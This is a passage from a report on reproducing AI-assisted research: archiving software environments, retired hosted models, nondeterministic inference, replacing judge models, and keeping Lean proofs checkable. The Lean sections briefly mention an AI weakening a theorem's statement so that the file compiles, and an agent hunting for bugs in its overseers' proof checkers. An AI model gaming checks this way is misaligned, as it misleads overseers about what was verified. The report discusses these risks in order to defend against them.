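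DejaGnu built on a later try, and just over half of the blocked packages had failed for similar reasons, so retrying would recover many of them. But rebuilding clearly depends heavily on the cache, and the Nix community has been discussing whether to delete some of its contents. An institution that relies on Nix should therefore keep its own copy of the sources and finished builds that its research packages use.

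### Lost sources and changed machines

Software can't be rebuilt from a recipe if its source code has disappeared. In January 2024, the Guix developers tried to download the source code for several past releases from the original addresses. For a release from December 2022, 3.6 percent of the files were missing or altered, and for one from May 2019 the figure was 8.5 percent. The effect on actual environments is larger because packages depend on one another. One of the missing files belonged to an old version of OpenJDK, which runs Java programs, and its loss would have made another 184 packages impossible to build.

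Guix can fetch missing source code from Software Heritage, which held 94 percent of the sources in Guix's then-current collection. The two systems' different hashes used to hinder this, but in January 2024 Software Heritage began computing Guix's kind of hash for the folders it archives. Another tool reconstructs the original compressed download, byte for byte, from the archived files and a short description of how they were packed. However, a researcher who returns to the 2019 version of Guix also gets its download code, which could recover little except Git repositories, so it may be unable to fetch other files even if the archive holds them.

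Maneage is a framework that builds all of a project's software from source. Authors who use it are instructed to deposit that software's source files with their data and code, which avoids this search.

A build can also fail because the date or the machine has changed. Malka and colleagues examined 179 Nix builds that failed every time, and 44 of them failed because of the date. One test used a security certificate that had expired in November 2021. Other builds failed because of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which neither Nix nor a container supplies. An old version of Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, failed to build because it accepted only Linux kernels 2.4 and 2.6.

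Some tests failed because of the processor they ran on. One test checked that a calculation gave 0.9272952180016123. It passed on an older machine, but on newer processors the result ended in 2 instead of 3. Other tests failed on an older processor because they used a stored copy of jaxlib, a machine learning library, that contained instructions the processor did not have. Building jaxlib from source would have adapted it to the older machine, because source code usually isn't tied to certain hardware the way compiled software is.

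GPUs make software environments harder to preserve, and most AI experiments need them. A container uses the GPU driver of the machine it runs on, but its image contains the libraries that communicate with that driver. An image built in 2026 contains code for the GPUs available then and may not run on later ones. Rebuilding from source only partly solves this, because Nvidia distributes some important libraries only in compiled form. Even if everything runs, a different GPU may give slightly different numbers.

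### Keeping the image, the recipe or the sources

A stored image avoids most of the trouble with servers and missing source code, but it is hard to inspect. It consists largely of compiled files, and a recipient cannot easily tell how those files were built. It is also hard to change in a controlled way. If an auditor suspects that a result depends on one version of scikit-learn, the obvious test is to replace only that version, but an installer running inside the old image may update other libraries too. With a complete recipe and its sources, the auditor can change one line and rebuild.

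| What someone keeps | What a checker can do with it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Run the original software at once | Large files; incompatible kernels, processors or GPU drivers; contents that are hard to inspect or vary |
| Recipe without sources | Read which software the researchers asked for, and try to rebuild it | Servers that have changed or closed; versions that the recipe leaves open |
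| Recipe with all sources | Inspect the software, change one part, rebuild it for another machine | Long and sometimes unreliable builds; tests that depend on the date; libraries that exist only in compiled form |

Every research package should at least contain the recipe and a list of the exact versions installed, since both are small text files. With the list, an auditor can see that the original forest used scikit-learn 0.20, even if the Dockerfile doesn't say so. For results that must remain runnable, it seems best to keep the image, the recipe and the sources together. The image is the quickest way to rerun the work in the first years, and the sources become more useful as hardware changes. Nix and Guix can also produce images that run in Docker, so a project can have a precise recipe without giving up containers.

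The image belongs in the data repository with the rest of the research package. Registries, the servers people normally download images from, are a poor place for the only copy, given that Malka and colleagues could not retrieve 2,079 images. An agent's software can export the image to a file at the end of a run and record its hash. It should export the image that produced the results, because a new build from the same Dockerfile may already differ.

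A virtual machine takes more space than a container, but it is worth using when the code depends on a particular kernel or the package has to last for decades. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so it can preserve software that works only with an old one. Its user can also set the clock back to 2026, which keeps expired certificates and other date checks from causing failures.

An emulator such as QEMU imitates a different type of processor in software. It becomes necessary when the original type is no longer available and nobody can compile the code for a newer one. Emulation is much slower than real hardware, which hardly matters for a script that computes averages but rules out most training runs. A virtual machine can use a real GPU, but only one that the old driver supports. Once no such GPU is left, anyone who wants to train the model again will have to adapt the code to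 new hardware.

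## Handling retired AI models and results that vary between runs

A researcher can include a copy of an open-weights model in the research package, but not of a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers. The company keeps the weights, the software that runs them, and any hidden instructions or filters, so the researcher can save only the requests and replies.

If a company withdraws a model, code that calls it stops with an error, but if the company changes the model behind a name, the code keeps running and gives no warning that its results may differ. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-4o in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the plain name could refer to a different one after each release, much as the Docker label `python:3.7` can refer to a newer base image. They also cite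 a test on prime numbers in which performance changed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Retirement dates and kept weights

According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. That is 16 months after the date in the model's name, and a study that used the model could easily still be in peer review by then.

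When OpenAI retires a model, the fine-tuned versions it hosts for customers stop working too. OpenAI also scheduled a shutdown on 30 November 2026 for its stored-prompt service and its Evals platform, where researchers could run and keep tests. Researchers therefore need their own copies of prompts and scores.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise may not cover intermediate versions, such as the early Claude Opus 4.8 in Chen and colleagues' study. Anthropic has not promised to keep offering the models it preserves. It says it still has to retire models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number.

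Keeping a retired model's weights makes a later rerun possible, but an outside checker needs the company's permission and help. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service, and to programmers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these requests liberally, but does not promise the same for other models.

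Even with access to the reopened model, a checker cannot compute a hash of weights stored on the company's computers, and has to trust the company's word that the weights, hidden instructions and filters are the original ones. Comparing the model's answers to old requests with the saved replies provides a partial test. If they are very different, something has probably changed.

Researchers also move on from models faster than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and counted only papers that used a model to produce a result. She defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half its peak. Lifespan fell by 23 percent with each later release year. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after a year and a half.

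This calculation includes the youngest models only if their use has already peaked, which could exaggerate the trend. Trišović repeated the analysis with stricter minimum ages and found only a slightly weaker effect. Her figures measure use rather than availability, and anyone with a copy of an unpopular open-weights model can still run it. For hosted models, use and availability are connected, since OpenAI described a group of models it shut down in March 2026 as having "declining usage".

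### Reruns of studies that used OpenAI's models

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) measured how much trouble retired models cause. They examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, all with experiments on language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those came with code and data that looked complete, but only five were complete and executable. They ran each of the five up to 30 times, partly reproducing two and failing to reproduce the other three.

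The table shows the problems they met in the 18 studies. Some studies had several.

| Problem | Studies |
|---|---|
| Incomplete artifacts | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting dependency versions | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete documentation | 4 |
| Artifacts that could not be executed | 2 |
| No handling of errors during a run | 2 |
| Retired outside service | 1 |

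Angermeir and colleagues point out that model retirement is the only problem specific to commercial language models, and that the others are familiar from older research software. Missing files had ruled out many more papers at an earlier stage. Of the 85 papers, 35 offered no code or data and another 15 offered too little to use. Model retirement was therefore not the main obstacle, but the researchers could do nothing about it, whereas they could sometimes fix a dependency by installing an older version.

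Vague model names made the five reruns hard to interpret. One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of a set of Python programs into other languages, without specifying the version. Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 version, and 95 percent of their results fell between about 46 and 55 percent. The original study may have used a better version, or the software Angermeir and colleagues had to assemble to run the translated programs may have differed from the original. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 version in March 2026 and scheduled the June version to shut down in October, so outsiders can no longer easily find out why the results differed.

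In another study, a new prompting method produced better summaries of code than a standard method. When Angermeir and colleagues reran the study, possibly with a newer version of GPT-3.5, the new method did worse than the standard one for two of the three programming languages. A change of model can therefore reverse a study's conclusion as well as shift its scores. OpenAI says that dated versions of its models stay stable, but Angermeir and colleagues could not test this because so few of the studies had specified one.

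### Open and closed models

Researchers can avoid the problem of retirement by using models that anyone can keep. In psychology, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to prioritise open models and standardise how they report model use.

Michaelov and colleagues give three reasons to prefer models with open weights. A downloaded copy does not change unless its owner changes it. Researchers can also run it without the hidden instructions, web searches or filters that a hosted service may add, which make it impossible to tell what caused a given behaviour. Open weights also let researchers see the probability of every possible next word and the model's internal activity, while most hosted services return only text. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for producing solutions that people can verify,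 such as mathematical proofs, and for showing that some system can do a task.

A laboratory could reply that the strongest models are closed and that an open model would do worse research. Michaelov and colleagues answer that reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders cannot reliably compare such a model with others. This argument is convincing for studies that measure models, but less so for research agents, because people can inspect and test the code an agent writes.

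A study can use closed models for some jobs and open models for others. A closed model can write the code, since the code runs without it afterwards. Any model that the experiment trains, measures or uses as a judge should have open weights if possible. If the claim is about a closed model, such as how often Claude deceives its users, no open model can replace it.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) proposes that every study of a closed model include at least one open model for comparison. The open model also helps someone who checks the study later locate a fault. If the open model still gets its published score but the closed model's score has changed, the data and scoring code probably still work, and the closed model is the likely cause.

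### Why the same request gives different answers

Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually samples, or picks one at random according to these probabilities. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answers should be identical.

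In practice, a model's answers to the same prompt often differ, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open-weights model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

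The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A GPU adds up long lists of numbers by splitting them into parts. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model. Thinking Machines found that repeating the same calculation with the same batch size gave identical results, so the variation on a server comes mainly from changes in its load.

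Results also vary with the type of GPU, because different types add numbers in different orders and round differently. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, using three types of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the answer text differed on at least one GPU for 31 to 100 percent of the problems.

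Rounding changes a token only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, but a long answer contains many chances for this. If a token flips with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flip in an answer of *L* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of differing between runs, the chance of at least one difference is 39 percent for 500 tokens and 99 percent for 5,000. After the first difference, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer usually diverges. Outputs with long chains of reasoning are therefore especially hard to reproduce exactly.

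Scores vary much less than texts, at least on large tests. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) ran models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on a 30-problem mathematics competition, but about 1 point on a 500-problem test. When the researchers stored and computed all numbers in 32 bits instead of the usual 16, the variation fell to zero on the competition and 0.1 points on the larger test.

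Some variation that looks random comes from unnoticed changes in the request. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the template for requests to Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran over two days, this alone changed the answers to as many as 38 percent of the problems. A checker who reruns such a test in 2031 will unknowingly send a different request unless the package contains the full text that the model received.

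### The price of identical answers

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the GPU add numbers in the same order no matter how many requests it handles at once. With this change, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman question. In a separate speed test, the change increased a job's running time from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvements.

Making one request repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 11 requests at once to a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. The server produced 931 tokens a second in its ordinary mode, but only 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower method. Their proposed system generates text at full speed, then, for requests that need repeatable answers, recomputes the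 tokens in fixed-size blocks. Where the results differ, it goes back and continues from the last matching token. More than half of the requests never need this correction.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that the standard method cut a server's output by up to 74 percent. They instead pad each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model is generating text, which gave 15 to 324 percent more output than the standard method. Their method guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, so it is of little use to a checker who has neither.

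Existing deterministic modes also have gaps. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. They varied how the server processed a request and checked whether the numbers used to choose each token stayed identical, bit for bit. Three of the four configurations matched every time with a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches with a Gemma model. They also wrote their own program, with a computer-checked proof that such variations cannot affect the result. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

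Cooper and colleagues' approach is probably the most useful for someone who will rerun the work on newer hardware. They fix the order of additions in the main calculations and use only operations whose rounding follows a published standard. The answers then matched across the three GPU types on all but one problem. The method should also work on future GPUs that follow the standard, although Cooper and colleagues tested it only on Nvidia's.

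Users of a hosted model cannot install any of this, and according to Michaelov and colleagues the providers of closed models do not offer fully deterministic output. With open weights, repeatable answers are worth the extra effort when a checker needs an exact comparison, because any mismatch then means that the model, data, software or hardware has changed. But repeatability does not make a score more accurate, since slightly different rounding could have produced many other scores. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average and its error over several sampled runs for anyone with enough computing power, and using 32-bit calculation for anyone who can do only one run at temperature zero.

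### How far a rerun may differ

A checker who cannot expect identical answers has to decide how large a difference matters. Suppose a model got 70 percent on a test of 200 items, and a rerun gives 62 percent. If every answer has an independent 70 percent chance of being right, one score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores is √2 times that, about 4.6 points. Two runs of an unchanged model will then differ by less than 1.96 × 4.6, or about 9 points, in 95 percent of cases, so the drop of 8 points does not show that anything has changed.

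A difference of 9 points or less doesn't show that the model is unchanged. If the model had become 5 points worse, two runs would differ by more than 9 points only about one time in five. Lowering the limit from 9 points to 2 would take a test with about 4,000 items.

The limit of 9 points is too wide if both runs use the same 200 items, as reruns usually do, because the model always gets some easy items right and some hard ones wrong. Suppose it always answers 120 items correctly and 40 incorrectly, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. The expected score is still 70 percent, but only 40 items can vary, so the 95 percent limit falls to 4.4 points. A drop of 8 points would then be strong evidence of a change.

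The two total scores do not show which case applies, but the saved results for each item do. If *b* items went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the checker can calculate

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*),

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 lies outside the 95 percent limits. A drop of 8 points on 200 items means that *b* exceeds *c* by 16. If 50 items got worse and 34 got better, *z* is 1.7, and chance could explain the drop. If 18 got worse and two got better, *z* is 3.6, and something has almost certainly changed.

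Each measure needs its own tolerance, because some vary more between runs than others. In one of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran 30 times, a model looked for security flaws in code. Its accuracy stayed between 50 and 54 percent, but its precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50 to 82 percent. The published precision of 75 percent counted as reproduced because it fell inside that range, but the range was so wide that almost any plausible figure would have. Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about this result.

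A tolerance is best based on repeated runs by the original researchers, because once a hosted model is retired, nobody can measure how much its scores vary. With an open-weights model, some of the runs should use another batch size or type of GPU, since repeats on one machine can miss much of the variation. The researchers should put the tolerance in the package with the scores, because a checker who chooses it after seeing the rerun can make almost any result pass or fail.

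### Saved answers and replacement judges

For every request to a model, the package should contain the full text sent, the model's name including its version date, the settings, the complete reply and the score. If a judge model gave the score, the package should also include the judge's full reply.

A retired judge causes a problem when people want to compare new results with old ones. Anyone who relies on a hosted judge, as Chen and colleagues did for some of their benchmarks, should prepare a replacement while the old judge still works:

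1. Choose an open-weights model as the new judge, so that its retirement will not force another change.
2. Collect saved answers that the old judge has scored, including many borderline cases, and add answers from newer models.
3. Have the old judge score all of them again, to learn how often it disagrees with itself.
4. Have the new judge score the same answers, and compare the verdicts case by case.
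5. Ask people to score a sample of the cases on which the judges disagree, since the old judge may be the one that is wrong.

The comparison has to be case by case because two judges can reach the same total while disagreeing on individual answers. For example, each may call 100 of 1,000 answers deceptive, with only 60 answers in common.

If the judges differ in a consistent way, researchers can correct for it. Suppose the new judge flags 90 percent of the answers that the old judge flagged and 5 percent of those it passed. If the old judge would flag a share *s* of some new set of answers, the new judge will flag about

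0.90*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*).

If the new judge flags 22 percent, then *s* is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 20 percent. Without the correction, an unchanged model would seem slightly more deceptive than before.

This correction holds only for answers like those in the comparison. Trišović mentions a study by Singh and others in which judges trained on the answers of current models did poorly on those of newer ones. The saved answers all come from older models, so only the newer models' answers in step 2 can show whether the two judges increasingly disagree.

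## Keeping computer-checked proofs checkable

Mathematical proofs avoid most of these difficulties if the AI writes them in a language that a computer can check. The checking program needs only the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a company has since retired the model that found it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. About 45 percent came with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Lean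 would have rejected a faithful formal version of the faulty argument.

OpenAI put the manuscripts and code in a GitHub repository with a protocol for revisions, and promised to add more formal proofs. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't specify which version of Lean the code needs, so anyone checking the proofs has to look for it in the project's files. For the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, outsiders have little besides the text, since OpenAI released only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The repository's description, which Fortnow (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Math Collection*, warns that some of these results "could have issues".

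### How Lean checks a proof

This short file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) :=
  ha.add hb
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The theorem's statement comes before `:=` and its proof comes after. The proof applies Mathlib's `Even.add` theorem to the assumptions that *a* and *b* are even.

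Lean first translates the text into a proof term, which spells out every logical step. In longer proofs, programs called tactics search for many of the steps. A small program called the kernel then checks the term against the rules of logic. The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, explains that a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. An AI may likewise have found a proof by luck or by copying someone's idea, but the kernel accepts it only if every step is valid.

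Kernels can have bugs too, and Lean code can run arbitrary commands on the computer that builds it. The manual's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and recommends checking them with the tool Comparator. A person writes the statement in one file, with a placeholder for the proof, and the AI supplies the proof in another file. Comparator checks that the statements in the two files match, that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms (assumptions that Lean accepts without proof).

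### How a proof stops working

A valid proof stays valid, but the text that produces the proof term decays like any other code. If Mathlib's maintainers renamed `Even.add` and later removed the old name, the file above would no longer compile. Lean had 12 releases in 2025, according to its creator (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*). At that rate, a proof from October 2026 will be about 120 releases out of date ten years later.

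*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, reports a test of the site's own 26 Lean files under the newest release. Two no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the other files now relied on an axiom missing from the site's list. It gives the example of a one-line theorem about even numbers. Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms for this theorem, and Lean 4.36.0 adds the axiom of choice because it finds a different proof of a minor fact that the theorem uses. The theorem still means the same thing, but Comparator, if set to permit only the original two axioms, would accept the file in the first release and reject it in the second.

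A changed definition could alter a theorem's meaning without causing an error. If a later version of Mathlib defined some class of objects more narrowly, an old theorem about that class might still compile but would cover fewer cases. Automatic tests can easily miss this. LeanEval, a benchmark for AI systems that write proofs, supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Its tests confirm that every problem statement compiles in both, but, as Reservoir's *lean eval* notes, they don't compare what the statements mean.

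### The files that fix the versions

A Lean project normally has three files that determine which software it uses:

- `lean-toolchain` names the version of Lean, for example `leanprover/lean4:v4.35.0`.
- `lakefile.toml` or `lakefile.lean` lists the libraries that the project asks for, such as Mathlib. It may leave their versions open.
- `lake-manifest.json` records the exact saved version, or commit, of each of those libraries and of every library they need in turn.

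Together they pin the proof software much more tightly than the Dockerfile pinned the software for the random forest. A checker should leave the manifest unchanged and so avoid running `lake update`, which replaces its entries with newer versions.

These files only refer to software, so they are useless if the software disappears. Someone who builds the project in 2036 will need the old Lean release and the source code of every library. Most people today also download a compiled copy of Mathlib from a server. Without that server, they would have to compile Mathlib's roughly 2.5 million lines themselves. Software Heritage identifies saved versions of code by the same commit hashes that the manifest lists, so they can look up a missing library there.

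### The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4

Lean 4 could not read files written for Lean 3. Volunteers moved Mathlib, then about a million lines, to Lean 4 using a translation program called mathport, and finished in July 2023. They had to correct much of the program's output by hand.

Other projects moved to Lean 4 only if someone ported them. OpenAI's installation instructions for MiniF2F, its set of competition problems for testing AI provers, use `leanpkg`, a build tool that Lean 4 replaced. Google DeepMind made a later version of MiniF2F by translating the set with mathport, correcting some of the formal statements, and adding descriptions in ordinary language so that readers could spot wrong statements more easily.

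The independent checkers took longer to move to Lean 4. Several people had written them for Lean 3, but a September 2023 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023) shows that nobody had yet converted them. Buzzard thought it was on nobody's priority list. For a time, then, Lean 4 users lacked the independent checks that Lean 3 users had.

### Freezing a proof or updating it

One way to keep a proof checkable is to store it with the Lean release and libraries it was written for, for example in a container image. The alternative is to update the proof whenever the checker changes. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed online collection, does this for Isabelle, another proof assistant. When a new version of Isabelle breaks an entry, its authors or Isabelle's developers repair it. The archive also keeps older versions of its entries for people with older releases of Isabelle.

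Repairing a proof does less harm than repairing an experiment, because a new proof establishes the theorem just as well. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters. He expects language models to take over much of the adjusting of proofs after a change. Anyone who relies on this has to make sure the model changes only the proof, since it could also get the file to compile by weakening the statement.

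AI-written proofs can be very long. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, five times as many as Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think this code probably has little continuing value because people can't easily build on it. They describe a team that tried to clean up an AI-written proof about sphere packing and found it easier to throw the code away and start again.

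An auditor only needs to be able to confirm the result, even if the code is inelegant, so it makes sense to freeze every proof when the agent finishes it and update only those that other work builds on. The best way to get a proof updated is probably to have it accepted into Mathlib, which more than 700 people have contributed to.

### Independent checkers and exported proofs

Freezing also preserves the checker's bugs, which is a serious weakness. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. But the proof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Developers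 have fixed both bugs, but copies of the two programs frozen in mid-July will always accept the false proof.

An auditor can avoid this by running newer checkers on an exported proof. `lean4export` writes the proof term to a file, along with all the definitions and theorems it depends on. An independent checker can then verify the file without Lean, Mathlib or any tactics, and without running the agent's code. The export program has to be compatible with the project's version of Lean, as Reservoir's *Comparator* notes, so the best time to make the file is when the agent finishes the proof.

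Exporting also makes it harder for an AI to cheat. An agent that knows which checkers its overseers use could look for a bug in each, and the Collatz proof shows that a single file can exploit two at once. But the agent can't test its proof against a checker that hasn't been written yet. Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

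Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, considers stored proof terms a waste of memory. Isabelle's kernel checks each step as it happens and normally keeps no such record. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI to search for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all the bugs the search found. Because the search was deliberate, these bugs don't show that independent checkers often catch errors in ordinary proofs. Storing proof terms also means that nobody has to get the old tactics working again to recheck an archived proof.

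Checkers are also improving. Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that the theorems it accepts can't contradict one another, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Compiler bugs could still undermine the checker, so Breitner also produced a version in another language. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

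The largest proofs are still hard to check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current method of exporting and rechecking does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. People who maintain these proofs should record how much memory and time a successful check took, so that if a later check fails, whoever runs it can tell whether the proof is broken or their computer is inadequate.

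For a check in 2036, the package should contain the following:

| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The project's code and version files | Reading the proof, or updating it |
| The source code of Mathlib and all other libraries, at the recorded commits | Looking up definitions; rebuilding the proof |
| The Lean release, with an environment in which it runs | Repeating the original check |
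| The exported proof, with a description of the file format | Checking with newer programs |
| The source code of at least two independent checkers | Reading the export if newer programs no longer accept the format |
| The statement in ordinary language, with notes on its definitions | Seeing whether the formal statement matches the claim |

### Reading the statement

No checker can tell whether the formal statement is the one the paper claims to prove. Buzzard gives an example equivalent to this one:

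```lean
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ¬ ∃ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k ∧ x^k + y^k = z^k
```

The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, whereas `ℕ` in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because an AI can prove it and the file will compile.

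Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but someone who finds the package in 2036 and sees that the code compiles could easily conclude that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

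Some formal statements are too long to read casually. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. A package should therefore record who has read which definitions, or later checkers will have to start again or assume that somebody else has read them.

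The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change it until it compiles, and may produce a valid but different proof of the same theorem. Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that OpenAI's result is correct. But the Lean code doesn't verify the argument in the paper, so anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check it separately.

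### Research without a formal proof

Most machine-generated research makes claims about the world, which no proof checker can confirm. For example, Chen and colleagues' finding that a training method makes a model less deceptive depends on what the model did when they tested it. Proof checkers are even less able to confirm judgements such as how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a smaller one, because nobody knows how to state those judgements formally.

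Alignment research includes some mathematics, and agents could write those parts in Lean. A theorem might show that an AI with certain goals will never resist being switched off. Lean's kernel could confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but only experiments could show whether a real model has those goals. Similarly, a proof that a scoring program computes its formula correctly would not establish that the benchmark measures honesty.

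## Testing a research package before it is archived

No program can check most research packages the way a proof checker checks a proof, so somebody has to install the software, run the experiments and judge whether the results match the paper. Computer science conferences have organised such tests, called artifact evaluation, since 2011. Later studies of these packages show how often they work for people other than their authors, and what to test before archiving one.

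### How a conference evaluates artifacts

D’Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, describe the procedure at a large conference on computer systems, where they organised it. Evaluation is voluntary and begins once the conference has accepted a paper:

1. The authors submit the paper, the package and an appendix. The appendix lists the hardware and software that the package needs and the main claims it supports, and explains how to run the experiments and compare the results.
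2. Three or four evaluators, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, check that they have the right equipment and that nothing obvious is missing.
3. The evaluators run the experiments on their own computers, on a research cloud or on the authors' machines. They can question the authors anonymously, and the authors can repair the package as problems come up.
4. The evaluators agree on which badges to award, and the authors deposit the final version under a DOI.

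In 2025 the conference recruited 98 evaluators for 45 packages. They had 19 or 20 days from submission to decision, compared with as many as 60 days in 2021.

The badges, which ACM defines, appear on the first page of the paper. The table follows ACM's wording as given in sysartifacts' *Badges* page for systems researchers and by the programming languages conference OOPSLA (2024).

| Badge | What it certifies | What may still be wrong |
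|---|---|---|
| Available | The package is in a public archive, with a DOI or similar identifier | The code may not run |
| Functional | The package is documented, complete, consistent with the paper and able to run | Many conferences ask only for a minimal working example |
| Reusable | The package is functional, and organised and documented well enough for others to build on | The results may differ from the paper's |
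| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' package | The team may not have tested every claim |

ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so readers need to check an old badge's version number to know what it means. Before the change, "replicated" meant that a different team had got the same result with the same experimental setup.

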